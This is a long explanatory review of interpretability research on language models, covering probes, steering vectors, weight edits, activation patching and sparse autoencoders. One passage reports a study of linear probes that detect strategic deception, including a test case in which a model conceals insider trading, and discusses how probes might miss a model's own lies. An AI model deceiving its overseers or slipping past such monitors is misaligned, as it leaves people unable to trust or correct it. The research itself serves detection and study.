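In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. A player who traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own flips the trapped discs to their own colour, so a single move can change many tiles. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on lists of moves from 20 million random legal games. Each move was one of 60 tokens, and the data didn't describe the board or which tiles were next to each other. The model learned to continue a game with a legal move 99.99 percent of the time. It did almost as well on games with one of the four possible openings when all games with that opening had been left out of its training data, so it can't simply have memorised games.

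The researchers then trained probes to classify each tile of the board as black, white or empty from the model's internal activations. The error rate of the linear probes never fell below 20 percent. On a network with random weights it was 27 to 29 percent, so training had apparently added little that a linear probe could read. Non-linear probes with one hidden layer got down to 1.7 percent, compared with about 26 percent on the random network. Li and colleagues concluded that the model did represent the board, but in a form that seemed "nonlinear in an essential way". This was awkward for the linear representation hypothesis, because the model had a feature that a linear probe could not find.

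Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same trained model but labelled each tile "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player to move. Linear probes for these labels reached 99.6 percent accuracy, better than the best non-linear probe for black and white (98.7 percent). In their tests, linear probes for black and white stayed at about 75 percent. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports almost identical figures for "mine" and "yours", and finds that a linear probe succeeds even on a single-layer version of the model.

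The XOR network explains why the choice of labels mattered so much. A disc is black if it is mine and black is to move, or if it is yours and white is to move. Colour is therefore the negated exclusive-or of ownership and turn, which no linear function of the two can compute. A non-linear probe can, so the non-linear probes of 2022 were probably computing colour from ownership and turn themselves. The size of the linear probes' error fits this explanation. About 53 percent of tiles are empty on average, and empty tiles are easy to identify. A probe that identified every empty tile and guessed the colour of the rest at random would be wrong 23.5 percent of the time, which is close to what both teams measured.

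Both teams also tested whether the model uses the board it represents. They took 1,000 unfinished games, chose one tile in each, and changed the activations so that the tile appeared to have switched owner. They then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting each illegal move included and each legal move omitted as an error. Without the change to the activations, the average was 2.72 errors per game. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations step by step until their non-linear probe decoded the new board, which reduced the average to 0.12. Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" or "yours" vector for that tile at each layer and got 0.10. Li and colleagues' earlier method also worked on boards that no legal game could produce.

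So the apparent non-linearity came from the observers' choice of labels. Black and white are the natural categories for someone watching a game, but a model that has to find legal moves for whoever plays next does better with "mine" and "yours". Nanda and colleagues give another example, in which a model that computes gravity might have a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. A researcher looking for distance would call that representation non-linear, even though it is linear in squared distance, the quantity in Newton's law.

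If researchers can always blame the labels when a linear probe fails, the hypothesis becomes very hard to refute. New labels therefore need support from something other than the probe's own score. In Othello, that support came from successful interventions and from the model's attention heads, some of which attended only to the player's own moves and others only to the opponent's. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) later trained seven kinds of language model on the game and also supported the idea that they learn the board's layout.

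### Places, dates and truth

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for something similar in Llama-2, a family of language models from Meta that handle many tasks rather than just Othello. They fed in news headlines and the names of places, historical figures and artworks, and saved the activations at the last token of each. They then trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude for the places and dates for the rest. For comparison, they also trained non-linear probes with 256 hidden neurons. The table gives R² for the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters.

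| Predicted from the name | Linear probe | Non-linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Location, worldwide | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| Location, United States | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| Location, New York City | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Year of death, historical figures | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Release date, songs, films and books | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| Publication date, headlines | 0.746 | 0.739 |

The non-linear probes were barely better and sometimes worse, so a linear probe can read nearly all the information the model holds about place and time. But part of the map might come from the probe rather than the model. Gurnee and Tegmark point out that a probe could score well on a model that has one feature per country but no information about where the countries are. The probe would only have to multiply the "is in France" feature by France's latitude, and do the same for every other country.

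Gurnee and Tegmark tested for this by leaving a whole country out of the probe's training and then using the probe to place that country's cities. For each city, they measured the share of other places that the probe put closer to the city's true location than the city itself. Random guesses would give 50 percent. The share rose from 7 percent to 16 percent when the country was left out. The probe generally put the held-out countries in the right direction from the others but in the wrong spot. For historical figures, leaving out a whole century made hardly any difference (11.5 against 11.9 percent). Gurnee and Tegmark call the geographical result weak evidence that the model itself has something like a map, with the probe supplying the conversion to latitude and longitude. That seems fair, and it means the 0.911 overstates how much of the familiar map is in the model.

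Truth is a harder target because it has no coordinates to check against, and because other properties tend to accompany it. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, wrote simple statements on several topics, half of them false, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam". Their preferred probe takes almost no training. Its direction is the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones:

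w = μ(true) − μ(false)

In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers were more than 95 percent accurate at classifying translations of Spanish words as correct or incorrect. The two kinds of statement have almost nothing in common except that each is true or false.

Marks and Tegmark tested whether truth probes merely detect how probable a text is, since true statements are usually more probable than false ones. They used statements containing "not", where the more probable wording can be false. After "The city of Paris is not in", for example, the model's top guess for a country is France, which makes the sentence false. Probes trained to distinguish likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on some datasets of this kind, so the truth probes must have picked up something else. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they could not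 distinguish truth from closely related properties, such as being commonly believed, because all their statements were uncontroversial.

The direction also depended on the size of the model. In the 13-billion-parameter model, true and false statements of the form "x is larger than y" separated along one direction, and statements with "smaller" separated along the opposite one. In the 70-billion-parameter model, both kinds of statements separated along the same direction. Larger models seem to develop a general direction for truth, while in smaller ones a probe may find only a direction that works for some kinds of statements.

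### Relations as linear maps

The studies above are about how a network stores a feature. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, made a bolder claim about computation: for some kinds of fact, a long stretch of a language model's processing is roughly equivalent to one linear step. Take the relation "plays the instrument". Let s be the model's activations at the end of the name "Miles Davis" in a middle layer, and o the final vector from which it predicts the word "trumpet". Many non-linear layers lie between the two, but the proposal is that

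o ≈ βWs + b

with the same W and b for every musician. A map of this form, a linear function plus a constant, is called affine. The researchers did not train W. They calculated how o responds to small changes in s for eight examples and averaged the results, and then set β, a single scaling factor for each model, to correct a tendency to underestimate the changes. Since nothing is trained on the answers, the worry that a probe has taught itself the task largely disappears.

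Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations, mainly on GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, and used only facts that the model got right. They measured faithfulness by how often the linear map's top prediction for the first token of the answer matched the model's own. The map matched the model for a majority of subjects in 48 percent of the relations, but did far worse on some of the others. GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, for example, but no linear method they tried matched it on more than 6 percent of them. The relations with the lowest faithfulness tended to have names of people or companies as answers, and the researchers suggest that there may be too many possible answers for the model to encode them linearly at a single layer.

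Even the successes depend on non-linear processing earlier in the model. The same method did much worse when the researchers applied it to the raw vector for the subject's name, before the early layers had added information about the subject. The model first assembles the facts about Miles Davis, then retrieves one of them with a nearly linear step.

Xia and Kalita's *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) later reached a higher faithfulness, 90 percent, on relations between forms of a word. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) warns that a map can look faithful when it and the model both keep giving the same default answer. Its maps for 28 relations still beat a baseline that always gives the most common answer by 33 to 37 percentage points, so defaults explain only part of the agreement between the maps and the model.

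The maps can also recover facts that a model does not output. Hernandez and colleagues wrote 11,891 prompts that repeated a falsehood, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and ended partway through the same sentence for GPT-J to complete. The model ranked the correct answer first for only 2 percent of the prompts. A linear map applied to its activations ranked it first for 54 percent and in the top three for 71 percent.

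### Circles, curves and magnitudes

For all their variety, these results fit a picture in which each feature has one direction. Some features do not fit it. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched language models for features that need more than one dimension and found that the days of the week lie on a circle, in order, with Sunday next to Monday. The months of the year do the same. If the days are numbered from 0 to 6 and day k sits at the angle θ = 2πk/7, its contribution to the activations is

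cos θ · w₁ + sin θ · w₂

where w₁ and w₂ are two directions at right angles.

No single direction separates all the days. Along the direction that points to Wednesday, Wednesday is at 1, Tuesday and Thursday are at 0.62, Monday and Friday are at −0.22, and Saturday and Sunday are at −0.90. A probe for "is it Wednesday?" would still be perfect with any threshold between 0.62 and 1, and the same is true of the other six days. A researcher could therefore train seven perfect probes without noticing that the days form a circle. We could describe the circle as seven overlapping directions, much like the pentagon in the superposition experiment, but that description leaves out the order of the days, which models use for sums such as "two days after Saturday".

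A circular feature is still linear in a weaker sense, because it occupies a plane and its contribution adds to those of other features just as a single direction's would. Two linear readings, along w₁ and w₂, fully recover its position. The circle rules out only the assumption that one number per feature is enough. The paper's title changed accordingly, from *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* to *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*.

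*When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, a 2025 paper by Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a more elaborate shape in Claude 3.5 Haiku. To start new lines at the right point in text of a fixed width, the model has to track how many characters the current line contains. It represents this count as a position along a curve that bends through about six dimensions. On a straight line, counts of 40 and 41 would be hard to tell apart unless the line were very long, and a separate direction for every count would take up far too much space. The curve is a compromise between the two. Gurnee and Tegmark had guessed in 2023 that models represent places somewhat similarly, by combining a limited number of reference points, and suspected that latitude and longitude were only a convenient projection of this.

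The clearest departure from linear structure comes from much simpler networks. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024) trained small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, to repeat a list of tokens. The smallest networks stored the tokens in the same directions at different sizes. This is roughly like storing the digits 4, 7 and 2 as the single number 4.72. Reading the second digit requires identifying the first and subtracting it. A linear probe can't do this, because 4.99 and 5.01 are almost the same number but their second digits are 9 and 0. Larger networks trained on the same task used separate directions. The result refutes the strong claim that networks use only directions, but it is weak evidence about language models, which are far larger and have a different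 design.

The direction that separates two kinds of input may also change with further training. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) compared a small language model before and after reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards good answers. In both versions, a single direction separated 200 reasoning problems from 200 factual questions with an AUROC of 1.00, but the direction was different in each. The cosine similarity between the two directions averaged about 0.45, an angle of roughly 63 degrees. Two random directions in a 1,024-dimensional space would typically have a cosine of about 0.03, so the new direction was still clearly related to the old one.

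The meaning of the direction is less clear. A simple classifier based only on which words appeared in each question was 96 percent accurate, so the probe may have detected the vocabulary of maths problems rather than anything about reasoning. The finding also comes from one model and 400 examples. Still, it is a practical reason to retrain a probe whenever the underlying model changes, because a perfect score on the new version does not imply that the old direction still works.

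### What a probe's accuracy leaves open

Suppose we add a third neuron to the XOR network, h₃ = ReLU(a), and give it an output weight of zero. A probe on the hidden layer can then read the bit a perfectly from h₃, although h₃ has no effect on the output. Gurnee and Tegmark caution that their own probes may likewise read information that the model doesn't use.

Marks and Tegmark compared their difference-of-averages direction with one from logistic regression, the standard way to train a linear probe. The two classified true and false translations about equally well. The researchers then pushed the activations for false statements along each direction to see whether the 13-billion-parameter model would label them true. They scored the results on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model treats false statements just as it treats true ones. With both probes trained on statements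 about cities, the logistic regression direction scored 0.13 and the difference of averages 0.77. The direction for likely text, which was often useless for detecting truth, scored 0.70 on the same test. So a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to whether its direction affects the model's output, and researchers have to test that by intervening on the activations.

A model may use a feature without always depending on it. In the second half of an Othello game, the model often identified the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where probes could read the whole board correctly. Nanda and colleagues suspect that it has shortcuts for nearly full boards. Changing the model's internal representation of the board still changed its moves in those positions, so it probably uses both the board and the shortcuts. Even an excellent board probe would therefore give an incomplete account of how the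 model chooses a move.

Probes can also fail on new kinds of input. Marks and Tegmark report that earlier truth probes failed on statements containing "not". A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Let t be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let a be +1 if the things it mentions belong together, like Paris and France, and −1 if they do not. In statements without "not", t and a are always equal, so a probe trained on them may well measure t + a, which is 2 for true statements and −2 for false ones. In statements with "not", a is the opposite of t, so t + a is 0 whether the statement is true or false.

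Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, found largely the same pattern in models from several developers. One direction separated true from false statements whether or not they contained "not", while another reversed when the statement was negated. A probe trained on both affirmative and negated statements can isolate the first direction. Marks and Tegmark had also found that probes transferred better when trained on statements together with their opposites. But this remedy requires researchers to anticipate negation, and statements may differ in other ways that nobody has anticipated.

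More recent probes for deception have transferred well. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, trained probes on simple examples, such as responses from a model told to be honest or dishonest, and tested them on more realistic cases, including one in which a 70-billion-parameter model conceals insider trading. The AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 percent of ordinary conversations, the probe caught 95 to 99 percent of the deceptive responses. The researchers still judged it inadequate as a robust defence.

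Their caution seems right, because a probe's score on known examples can't show how it will respond to a kind of deception missing from those examples. For instance, the probe may respond to the model playing a dishonest role, which would be enough to score well on a test that assigns that role. To check whether it also responds to lies a model tells for its own reasons, researchers would need examples of such lies, and they can label those only if they have another way to identify them.

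## What happens when directions or weights are changed

A linear probe can read information that a network never uses, so changing the activations is a stricter test. If shifting them along a direction changes the output as expected, the later layers must respond to that direction. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) say that successful steering provides stronger evidence than probing does that networks represent features linearly, because it shows that models use the information, at least in the contexts tested. But an intervention can also put a network into a state it would never reach by itself, and then the intervention's success may reveal little about how the network normally works.

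### Adding a vector to the activations

The basic formula for steering is

h′ = h + αv

where h is the activation vector at some layer, v is the steering vector and α is the strength. A negative α pushes the other way. To get v, researchers usually collect prompts with and without some property and take the difference between the average activations, as Marks and Tegmark did for truth.

Turner and colleagues made a steering vector from only two prompts. They ran GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, on "Love" and on "Hate", and subtracted the "Hate" activations at one layer from the "Love" activations. They then gave the model a new prompt and added a multiple of this vector at the same layer. After "I hate you because", the unsteered model produced an insult, while the steered model wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

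The researchers picked each of these examples as the most striking of three attempts, but they also measured the effect. Adding a vector for weddings at the best layer raised the share of completions with wedding-related words from about 2 percent to more than 90 percent, and barely affected the model's answers to unrelated factual questions. In later experiments, they steered Llama-3 to continue negative film reviews in a positive tone. It did so 67 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent without steering, but its text became noticeably less fluent.

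Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, used steering to make models more truthful. They tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. First they trained a linear probe on each attention head of LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta. The best probe distinguished true answers from false ones 83 percent of the time, and probe accuracy exceeded the accuracy of the model's own answers by about 40 percentage points. They then picked the 48 heads with the most accurate probes. As the model generated each token, they shifted each head's output along its truth direction by 15 standard deviations, far outside the usual range.

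The main score multiplies the share of true answers by the share of informative ones, so a model can't do well by always replying "I have no comment". Alpaca, a version of LLaMA that follows instructions, rose from 32.5 to 65.1 percent. The gain depended heavily on the choice of direction. On LLaMA-7B, the directions from the trained probes raised the score from 30.5 to 34.8 percent, while the difference of averages raised it to 42.3. Random directions raised it only to 31.2, so the improvement didn't come merely from disturbing the model.

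Other results from the same paper are less impressive. When Alpaca had to rank a true answer above several false ones, steering improved its accuracy only from 27.8 to 31.9 percent. When each method could use 5 percent of the questions, LLaMA-7B scored 49.5 percent with worked examples in its prompt and 43.5 percent with steering. Li and colleagues also say they do not claim to understand mechanistically what the shift does inside the model.

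Steering also works outside language models. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a network that another team had trained to reach a piece of cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When it was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. The researchers ran the network on the same maze with and without the cheese, and took the difference in activations as a "cheese vector". Across 100 mazes, subtracting this vector made the network much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. The network often behaved as though the cheese weren't there.

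Adding the vector had no effect. If the rest of the network were linear, adding and subtracting the vector would shift the network's raw outputs by equal and opposite amounts, so the later layers probably respond to it non-linearly. A vector for the top right corner showed the reverse pattern, working when added but not when subtracted.

Mini and colleagues also found eleven channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations laid over the maze, that track the cheese. They could often steer the network to a chosen place by changing one activation out of 32,768. Moving the cheese itself steered the network better than editing all eleven channels, which suggests that other parts of the network also track the cheese.

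### Changing the weights

Li and colleagues add the same steering vector at every token, so they can build it into a model permanently by changing the constants in its layers, which is a small edit to the weights. ROME, a method Kevin Meng and colleagues published in 2022, edits the weights more selectively to change a single fact.

ROME treats the output matrix W of an MLP layer as a memory that maps keys to values. To move the Eiffel Tower to Rome, it takes as its key k the layer's typical hidden activation at the end of the words "Eiffel Tower". It then finds a target output t that would make the model continue "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome", and changes the matrix so that the key produces the target:

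W′ = W + abᵀ, chosen so that W′k = t

Here a and b are vectors, and a change of this form is called a rank-one edit. For any activation x, it adds (b·x)a to the layer's output, which pushes the output along a by an amount that depends on how far x extends along b. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that ROME picks the rank-one edit that meets the condition while adding as little variation as possible to the layer's output on other inputs.

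Task vectors involve all the weights at once. If θ₀ stands for the weights of a pretrained model and θ_A for its weights after fine-tuning on task A, the task vector is τ_A = θ_A − θ₀. Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues, who introduced the idea in 2022, found that subtracting such a vector can weaken an ability and that adding several can combine abilities:

θ = θ₀ + λ(τ_A + τ_B)

With λ = ½, this is the average of the two fine-tuned models. Such averages often work well because models fine-tuned from the same starting point mostly keep their neurons in the same roles. The two XOR networks had their neurons in different orders, so their average failed.

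Fine-tuning also tends to change the weights only slightly, and a network's output is roughly linear in its weights for small changes, even if it is highly non-linear in its input. Take a network that computes y = uwx, with u and w both equal to 1. If fine-tuning on one task raises u by 0.1 and fine-tuning on another raises w by 0.1, each change alone gives 1.1x. Together they give 1.21x, close to the 1.2x from adding the two changes. If each task instead raises its weight by 1, each change alone doubles the output, but together they quadruple it, whereas adding the two changes would triple it. Turner and colleagues regard weight arithmetic as separate evidence that models build their representations from parts. It is weak evidence that anyone knows what the parts are, because engineers can add two sets of weights without knowing what any weight does.

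### Editing a fact where it isn't stored

Meng and colleagues used a method called causal tracing to choose which layers to edit. They run the model on a prompt, then run it again with random noise added to the subject's name. In one example about the Space Needle's location, the noise cut the probability of the answer "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. They then restore the original activations at one place in the noisy run. If the right answer becomes likely again, that place seems to hold the fact.

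Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that edits to a fact did not work better at the layers where tracing located it. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly, then used ROME to overwrite each one at several layers. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing result and the success of the edit was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 percent. Other editing methods, models and datasets gave similar results.

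The correlation is low partly because ROME nearly always works. On average, it achieved 99 percent of the greatest possible increase in the new answer's probability at layer 6, and more than 96 percent at every other layer tested except the last. That leaves little variation for tracing to predict, and it also means that a successful edit is almost no evidence that the fact was stored in the edited layer. Every layer adds its output to the same residual stream, so one layer's output can override another's.

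Hase and colleagues tried to restore the connection between tracing results and editing success by making the editing task more like tracing. They added noise to the subject and edited the model to give the right answer despite the noise. Tracing results then predicted editing success to some extent, but always editing an early-to-middle layer still worked better than using the tracing results to choose a layer. They conclude that causal tracing gives insight into how models store facts but doesn't show which layer to edit.

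### A patch that opens an unused pathway

Makelov and colleagues found a specific way in which an intervention can succeed in the wrong place. They studied activation patching along a single direction v of length 1:

h_patched = h + (v·h′ − v·h)v

Patching along a direction v replaces the part of an activation h that lies along v with the corresponding part of h′, the activation from another run, and leaves the rest of h unchanged. The patch changes the output as intended only if the two runs differ along v and the later layers respond to v. A direction can meet both conditions by combining two unrelated directions, one along which the runs differ and another to which the later layers respond.

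Their smallest example is a network that copies its input. An input x produces the hidden activations (x, 0, x), and the output is 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃, which equals x. The neuron h₁ varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The neuron h₂ is connected but dormant, since it is always zero. Only h₃ carries the signal. Suppose we patch from a run on the input 5 into a run on the input 1:

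| Patch | Hidden activations | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Both h₁ and h₂, in full | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The one direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

In the last row, the runs differ by 4 in h₁ and are the same in h₂. Patching along the diagonal turns this difference into an increase of 2 in each neuron. The increase in h₁ has no effect, but the increase in h₂ passes through a weight of 2 and adds 4 to the output. The result looks the same as if the patch had replaced the signal, even though the signal normally passes through neither neuron.

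Real networks have many disconnected dimensions. An MLP layer in GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream with 768 dimensions, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions of its hidden activations have no effect on its output. Makelov and colleagues gave the model sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", where the next word should be "Mary". Earlier work had found that attention heads pass along the position of the repeated name, and that the MLP layer between them contributes very little. Makelov's team nevertheless used gradient descent to search that layer for a direction that would make the model act as if the names had swapped places. They did the same in the residual stream, which all the signals have to pass through.

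The table shows how much each patch reduced the right name's lead over the wrong name in the model's scores. A reduction above 100 percent means the wrong name scores higher on average.

| Patch | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Along the direction found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, all three patches have similar effects. In the MLP layer, most of the effect depends on a part of the direction that can't influence anything by itself, and replacing the whole layer's activations slightly strengthens the right answer. The search found an effective direction in the MLP layer even after the researchers replaced the layer's weights with random numbers.

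Dormant pathways also help explain the results on editing. Makelov and colleagues closely approximated many of ROME's edits by intervening along one direction in an MLP layer, and the effect almost disappeared when they removed the disconnected part of that direction. A rank-one edit can therefore work by activating a dormant pathway, whether or not the layer stores the fact.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". Some of them had developed the search method in question, and they regard such directions as discoveries about how networks spread information across neurons. When they apply the test for an illusion to h₃, the neuron that carries the signal in the small network, the test seems to classify it as an illusion, though it is the one direction that everybody accepts. Part of h₃ counts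 as disconnected, because a change in h₃ can be cancelled by an opposite change half as large in h₂. Without that part, the patch keeps only 20 percent of its effect and gives 1.8 instead of 5.

The 20 percent figure depends on how we scale the remaining vector. If we stretch it back to length 1, as the patching formula requires, the output is 5 again. The same happens with the diagonal direction, so the test can't distinguish the good direction from the bad one in this network. Makelov and colleagues themselves called the distinction artificial in an example this small, because rotating the hidden layer swaps the two directions.

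The reply's objections to the experiments on real models are more serious. The MLP patch made GPT-2 choose the wrong name in only 4.2 percent of cases, compared with 74.8 percent for the residual stream patch. Wu and colleagues would call the MLP result a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues argue that models often divide a signal among several components, and that three patches of this strength would together change the answer. Wu and colleagues also point out that each direction for changing a fact was fitted to a single pair of facts and would probably not work on others.

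Much of the dispute is about what to call the result. The experiments in the reply also found hardly any information in the MLP layers about the names' positions, so the two groups largely agree on where the signal normally travels. Someone who relied on patching the direction in the MLP layer alone would have been wrong about that route. Patching the whole layer as well is an easy way to catch the mistake.

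### Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

The early demonstrations did not show how often steering works. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) found that the effect of the same vector varies a lot from input to input, and that for some concepts much of this variation comes from irrelevant biases. Many vectors still worked when the researchers made reasonable changes to the prompts, but others failed.

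*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering is less reliable when the activations for the two kinds of prompt overlap, and when the differences between paired prompts point in different directions. The steering vector is the average of these differences. If two differences of equal length are at right angles, their average has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with each of them. If they are opposite, the average is zero and cannot be used for steering. Researchers can check for both problems before using a vector. Barez and colleagues make the broader claim that people cannot reliably control what neural networks do.

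Wu, Arora and colleagues, several of whom had also written the reply to Makelov and colleagues, ran the broadest comparison with simpler methods in *AxBench* (2025). They tested 500 concepts on two versions of Gemma 2, an open model from Google. One task was to detect a concept in a text, and the other was to make the model include the concept while following an unrelated instruction. For the second task, another language model graded each response from 0 to 2 for the concept, the instruction and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three grades, so a fluent, helpful answer that left out the concept scored zero.

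| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Asking the model to include the concept worked best, and it requires no access to the activations. The linear probe was among the best methods for detecting concepts but among the worst for steering. Marks and Tegmark had found the same gap between reading and changing with truth. With every method, stronger steering also made the model worse at following the instruction. Still, ReFT-r1, which steers with one direction per concept, scored more than twice as high as the difference of averages. Ordinary steering vectors may therefore have done poorly more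 because of how researchers find directions than because useful directions don't exist.

The low score for sparse autoencoders also depended partly on the choice of features. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used examples of each concept to select and label features, and came close to LoRA's score on the same benchmark. That is a large improvement, although LoRA itself had scored well below prompting. Their method also gives up some of the original appeal of sparse autoencoders, which was that they find features without labelled examples.

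Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models*, address a different weakness: two kinds of text can differ in ways that their average activations don't show. Suppose a feature is equally often +1 and −1 in one kind of text and always 0 in another. Both averages are 0, so the steering vector omits the feature. But the average of the feature's absolute value is 1 in the first kind of text and 0 in the second. The method multiplies the activations by a large random matrix and applies a non-linear function, so that some differences of this sort appear in the averages. It then adds the steering vector in the larger space and maps the result back. It outperformed ordinary steering on tests of truthfulness and on multiple-choice questions. If the explanation is right, behaviours differ partly in how activations vary, and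 adding a fixed vector based on the difference of averages will miss that part.

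## Splitting a network's activity into meaningful parts

Probes and steering vectors start from a concept that a researcher has chosen, such as truth or weddings, so they can't find concepts that nobody thought to look for. To discover those, researchers have tried to list everything a layer represents and label the entries afterwards. They first treated each neuron as an entry, then used entries learned by a second network, and in 2026 some returned to neurons.

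### GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2's neurons

In May 2023, Steven Bills, Nick Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI published *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons in its MLP layers, too many for people to inspect, so the researchers had GPT-4 write a short explanation of each one.

For each neuron, GPT-4 received a few passages that strongly activated the neuron, along with its activation at every token, and had to describe what the neuron responded to. To test the description, the researchers had GPT-4 simulate the neuron. They gave it the description and some passages without the activations, and asked it to estimate how strongly the neuron would fire at each token. The score was essentially the correlation between the estimated and real activations, so a perfect description would score 1 and a useless one about 0.

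Most of the descriptions scored badly. Only 5,203 neurons (1.7 percent) had a description that scored above 0.7. A score of 0.7 means that the description explained about half of the variation in the neuron's activity (0.7² = 0.49). That test mixed random passages with ones that activated the neuron strongly. On random passages alone, only 732 neurons (0.2 percent) had a description that scored above 0.7. Cammarata's October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* describes the 1.7 percent as the result of the project's most generous measure.

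A low score can mean that the neuron has no simple meaning, that GPT-4 failed to find its meaning, or that GPT-4 found the meaning but was bad at estimating activations. Descriptions by human contractors also scored poorly, so GPT-4's writing was not the only problem. The researchers thought the typical neuron was polysemantic. The same year, another group used probes restricted to a few neurons and reported clear cases of both single-meaning neurons and superposition in language models. If superposition is common, many features lie along directions that don't line up with any neuron, and better descriptions of neurons would not help much.

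### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder searches for those directions without labelled examples. It is a small network that researchers train on another network's activations:

f = ReLU(Eh + c)
ĥ = Df + d

Here h is an activation vector from the network under study. The matrix E and the constants c turn h into f, a list of strengths, one for each dictionary entry. The list is usually much longer than h. The matrix D and the constants d then turn f into ĥ, an approximation of h. Each column of D is one entry's direction, with length fixed at 1. The second line is the same sum of strengths times directions as in the linear representation hypothesis, except that the autoencoder has to learn the directions.

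Training adjusts both matrices and the constants to minimise

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term is the squared distance between the original and the copy. The second is a penalty equal to the total strength of the entries used, multiplied by a weight λ that the researchers set. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could copy h in countless ways, most of which would use much of the dictionary at once and have no particular meaning. The penalty favours copies that use few entries. Researchers hope that describing the activations with few entries also captures how the network itself organises them.

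This works for the three arrows in a plane, 120 degrees apart. Let the arrows be both the rows of E and the columns of D, and set the constants to zero. If only feature 1 is active, the ReLU removes the interference as before, and D returns exactly the first arrow. The autoencoder has recovered three features from two numbers. In practice, the arrows aren't known in advance, and the autoencoder has to learn them from a large collection of activations.

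The sparsity penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate feature strengths. For a single feature whose true strength is 1, the loss is (1 − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the autoencoder outputs a strength of 0.9. Later designs avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest strengths for each input.

After training, people or language models label each entry by looking at the passages that activate it most. Researchers usually call the entries features, but further tests are needed to determine whether each one matches a property that the network represents.

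### From 512 neurons to GPT-4

In the autumn of 2023, Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues published results from sparse autoencoders trained on the residual streams of two small open models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. Under OpenAI's simulation procedure, the autoencoders' entries scored higher than single coordinates, random directions and directions from standard statistical methods such as principal component analysis. But the autoencoders' copies of the activations were far from perfect. When the researchers substituted these copies for the activations at one layer of the smaller model, its perplexity rose from 25 to 40. This means, roughly, that the model's uncertainty rose from that of a choice among 25 equally likely next tokens to that of a choice among 40.

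*Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) studied an even smaller model, a transformer with a single layer and 512 MLP neurons. One of its neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The researchers trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries on the neurons' activations and focused on one with 4,096. It had separate entries for Arabic script, DNA sequences and base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits.

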